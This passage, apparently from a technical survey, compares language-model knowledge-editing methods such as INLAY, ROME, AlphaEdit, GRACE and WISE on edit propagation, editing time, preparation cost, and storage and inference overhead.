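| INLAY | 0.225 / 0.313 / 0.051 | 0.287 / 0.346 / 0.170 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.141 / 0.170 / 0.082 | 0.168 / 0.206 / 0.093 |
| ROME | 0.131 / 0.166 / 0.063 | 0.145 / 0.165 / 0.107 |
| Unedited model | 0.074 / 0.026 / 0.170 | 0.152 / 0.043 / 0.372 |

Putting the fact in the prompt gave the best overall score on both models. WISE propagated edits slightly better on GPT-J but preserved little of the model's other knowledge about the subject. It was the only method that kept its earlier edits in place during the test, so its scores are not fully comparable with the other methods' scores.

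The prompt raised preservation above the unedited model's level, so the extra text helped the model answer questions whose answers the edit had not changed. That part of the prompt's advantage is unrelated to editing.

The prompt did much worse on CounterFact. In Singh's tests on GPT-J, it scored 0.86 for reliability, 0.46 for generalization and 0.46 for locality, while INLAY scored 1.00, 0.87 and 0.83.

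Edits often fail to carry over to related facts because the editing method optimizes the answer to only one question. ROME's calculation, for example, only makes "Paris" likely after the edited prompt. It doesn't optimize for "France" when someone asks for the country, and the model may answer that question using other weights that still encode the United States. GRACE also optimizes its stored values only for the edited prompt's answer.

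INLAY allows even less inference, because it acts only after the model's reasoning has finished. If INLAY's gate wrongly matches the country question to the location question, the model will name a city instead of a country. A sentence in the prompt, by contrast, is available to the attention layers throughout the computation, so the model can combine it with information about Paris already in its weights.

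Another way to reach related facts is to split a question into steps and look up each one in the store. Singh tried this with INLAY on multi-step questions from MQuAKE-CF. At first, 5.0% of the answers were correct, compared with 22.5% when the model answered in one go. The system stopped whenever a step had no stored edit, and most questions involved only one edited fact. When Singh let the model answer the remaining steps from its own knowledge, accuracy rose to 47.5%.

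### Time to write an edit

ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, GRACE and WISE all use gradient descent for each edit, which usually takes several seconds. The table compares timings from two papers, neither of which states the hardware. Huang and colleagues report the time per record, and each record requires two edits with these methods.

| Editor | Qwen2.5-7B, seconds per edit (Singh) | LLaMA-3-8B, seconds per two edits (Huang and colleagues) |
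|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 6.8–7.0 | 8.1 |
| ROME | 9.3 | 38.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| WISE | 27.1 | 25.9 |
| MEMIT | 34.3 | 11.7 |

MEMIT is the slowest editor in one column and the second fastest in the other. Batching probably explains much of the difference, because Huang and colleagues made their edits in batches of 100 and MEMIT solves for a whole batch at once.

Model size affects editing time less than one might expect. In the same tests, GRACE took 20.9 seconds per record on GPT-2 XL, which has about a fifth of LLaMA-3-8B's parameters. Hartvigsen and colleagues had reported 0.13 seconds per edit on GPT-2 XL. Hardware, software and the number of training steps all affect these timings, so comparisons between papers are only rough.

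INLAY needs no gradient descent because an edit only adds a row to its table. Singh reports that an edit takes 5 to 15 milliseconds, although the results for GPT-2 XL list 0.15 and 0.34 seconds. Even at 0.34 seconds, INLAY is much faster than the editors listed in the table.

The adapter timings are hard to interpret because two of Yu and colleagues' tables seem inconsistent. In one, measured on a 40 GB A100 GPU, per-edit LoRA took 86 milliseconds per edit after 100 edits and 850 after 50,000, because a larger collection takes longer to maintain. LadderEdit's time rose from 93 to 150 milliseconds over the same range, and it became faster than per-edit LoRA at about 2,000 edits. In the other table, LadderEdit is still slower at 10,000 edits, taking 124 milliseconds compared with 86 for per-edit LoRA.

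These figures probably leave out most or all of the adapter's training, since 86 milliseconds is enough for only a few training steps on a model of this size. They should not be compared directly with the times for GRACE or AlphaEdit.

### One-time preparation

AlphaEdit and MEMIT need statistics about the model's existing knowledge before the first edit. Singh reports that computing them for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL takes about three hours. That is a long time for a handful of corrections, but spread over 10,000 edits it adds only about one second per edit.

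AlphaEdit would take a little over two hours on LLaMA-3-8B with an H200 processor, judging from timings by Eskandar and colleagues. This excludes the eigendecomposition that produces the projector.

The projector also uses about 0.8 GB of memory per edited layer during editing. AlphaEdit keeps a second matrix of the same size for the keys of earlier edits, so five layers need about 8 GB. Neither matrix has to be stored with the finished model.

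### Storage growth and inference

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit don't increase the model's size or inference time once the editing is done, because each edited matrix has the same dimensions as the one it replaces.

WISE adds a fixed amount of storage if it merges everything into one side memory. On LLaMA-2-7B, Wang and colleagues measured 0.64% more parameters, 4% more GPU memory and about 3% more inference time, however many edits the memory held. The version with several side memories compares them for each prompt and was about 7% slower after 3,000 edits.

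MEMOIR's storage grows only slightly with each edit, because each edit's mask needs 14,336 bits, or about 1.8 kilobytes. Yu and colleagues report 0.14 GB for 10,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, nearly all of it for the extra weight matrix.

Methods that store a separate value or adapter for every edit need more storage. The table gives approximate figures for LLaMA-3-8B at two bytes per number. The GRACE estimate assumes that the codebook replaces the output of a second feed-forward matrix and that no edits share an entry.

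| Method | Storage added by each edit | Storage for 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | None | None |
| MEMOIR | 1.8 KB | 0.14 GB |
| GRACE | 37 KB | 0.37 GB |
| LadderEdit | 1.9 MB | 19.4 GB |
| Per-edit LoRA | 10.1 MB | 100.9 GB |

GRACE and the adapter methods also need a lookup for every prompt. GRACE made inference 1.32 times slower in its original tests. Yu and colleagues describe how each method finds its edits but give no inference times, so the time needed to search 50,000 adapters and load the right one is unknown. When the adapters don't all fit in GPU memory, the system also has to fetch the right one from slower storage before it can answer.
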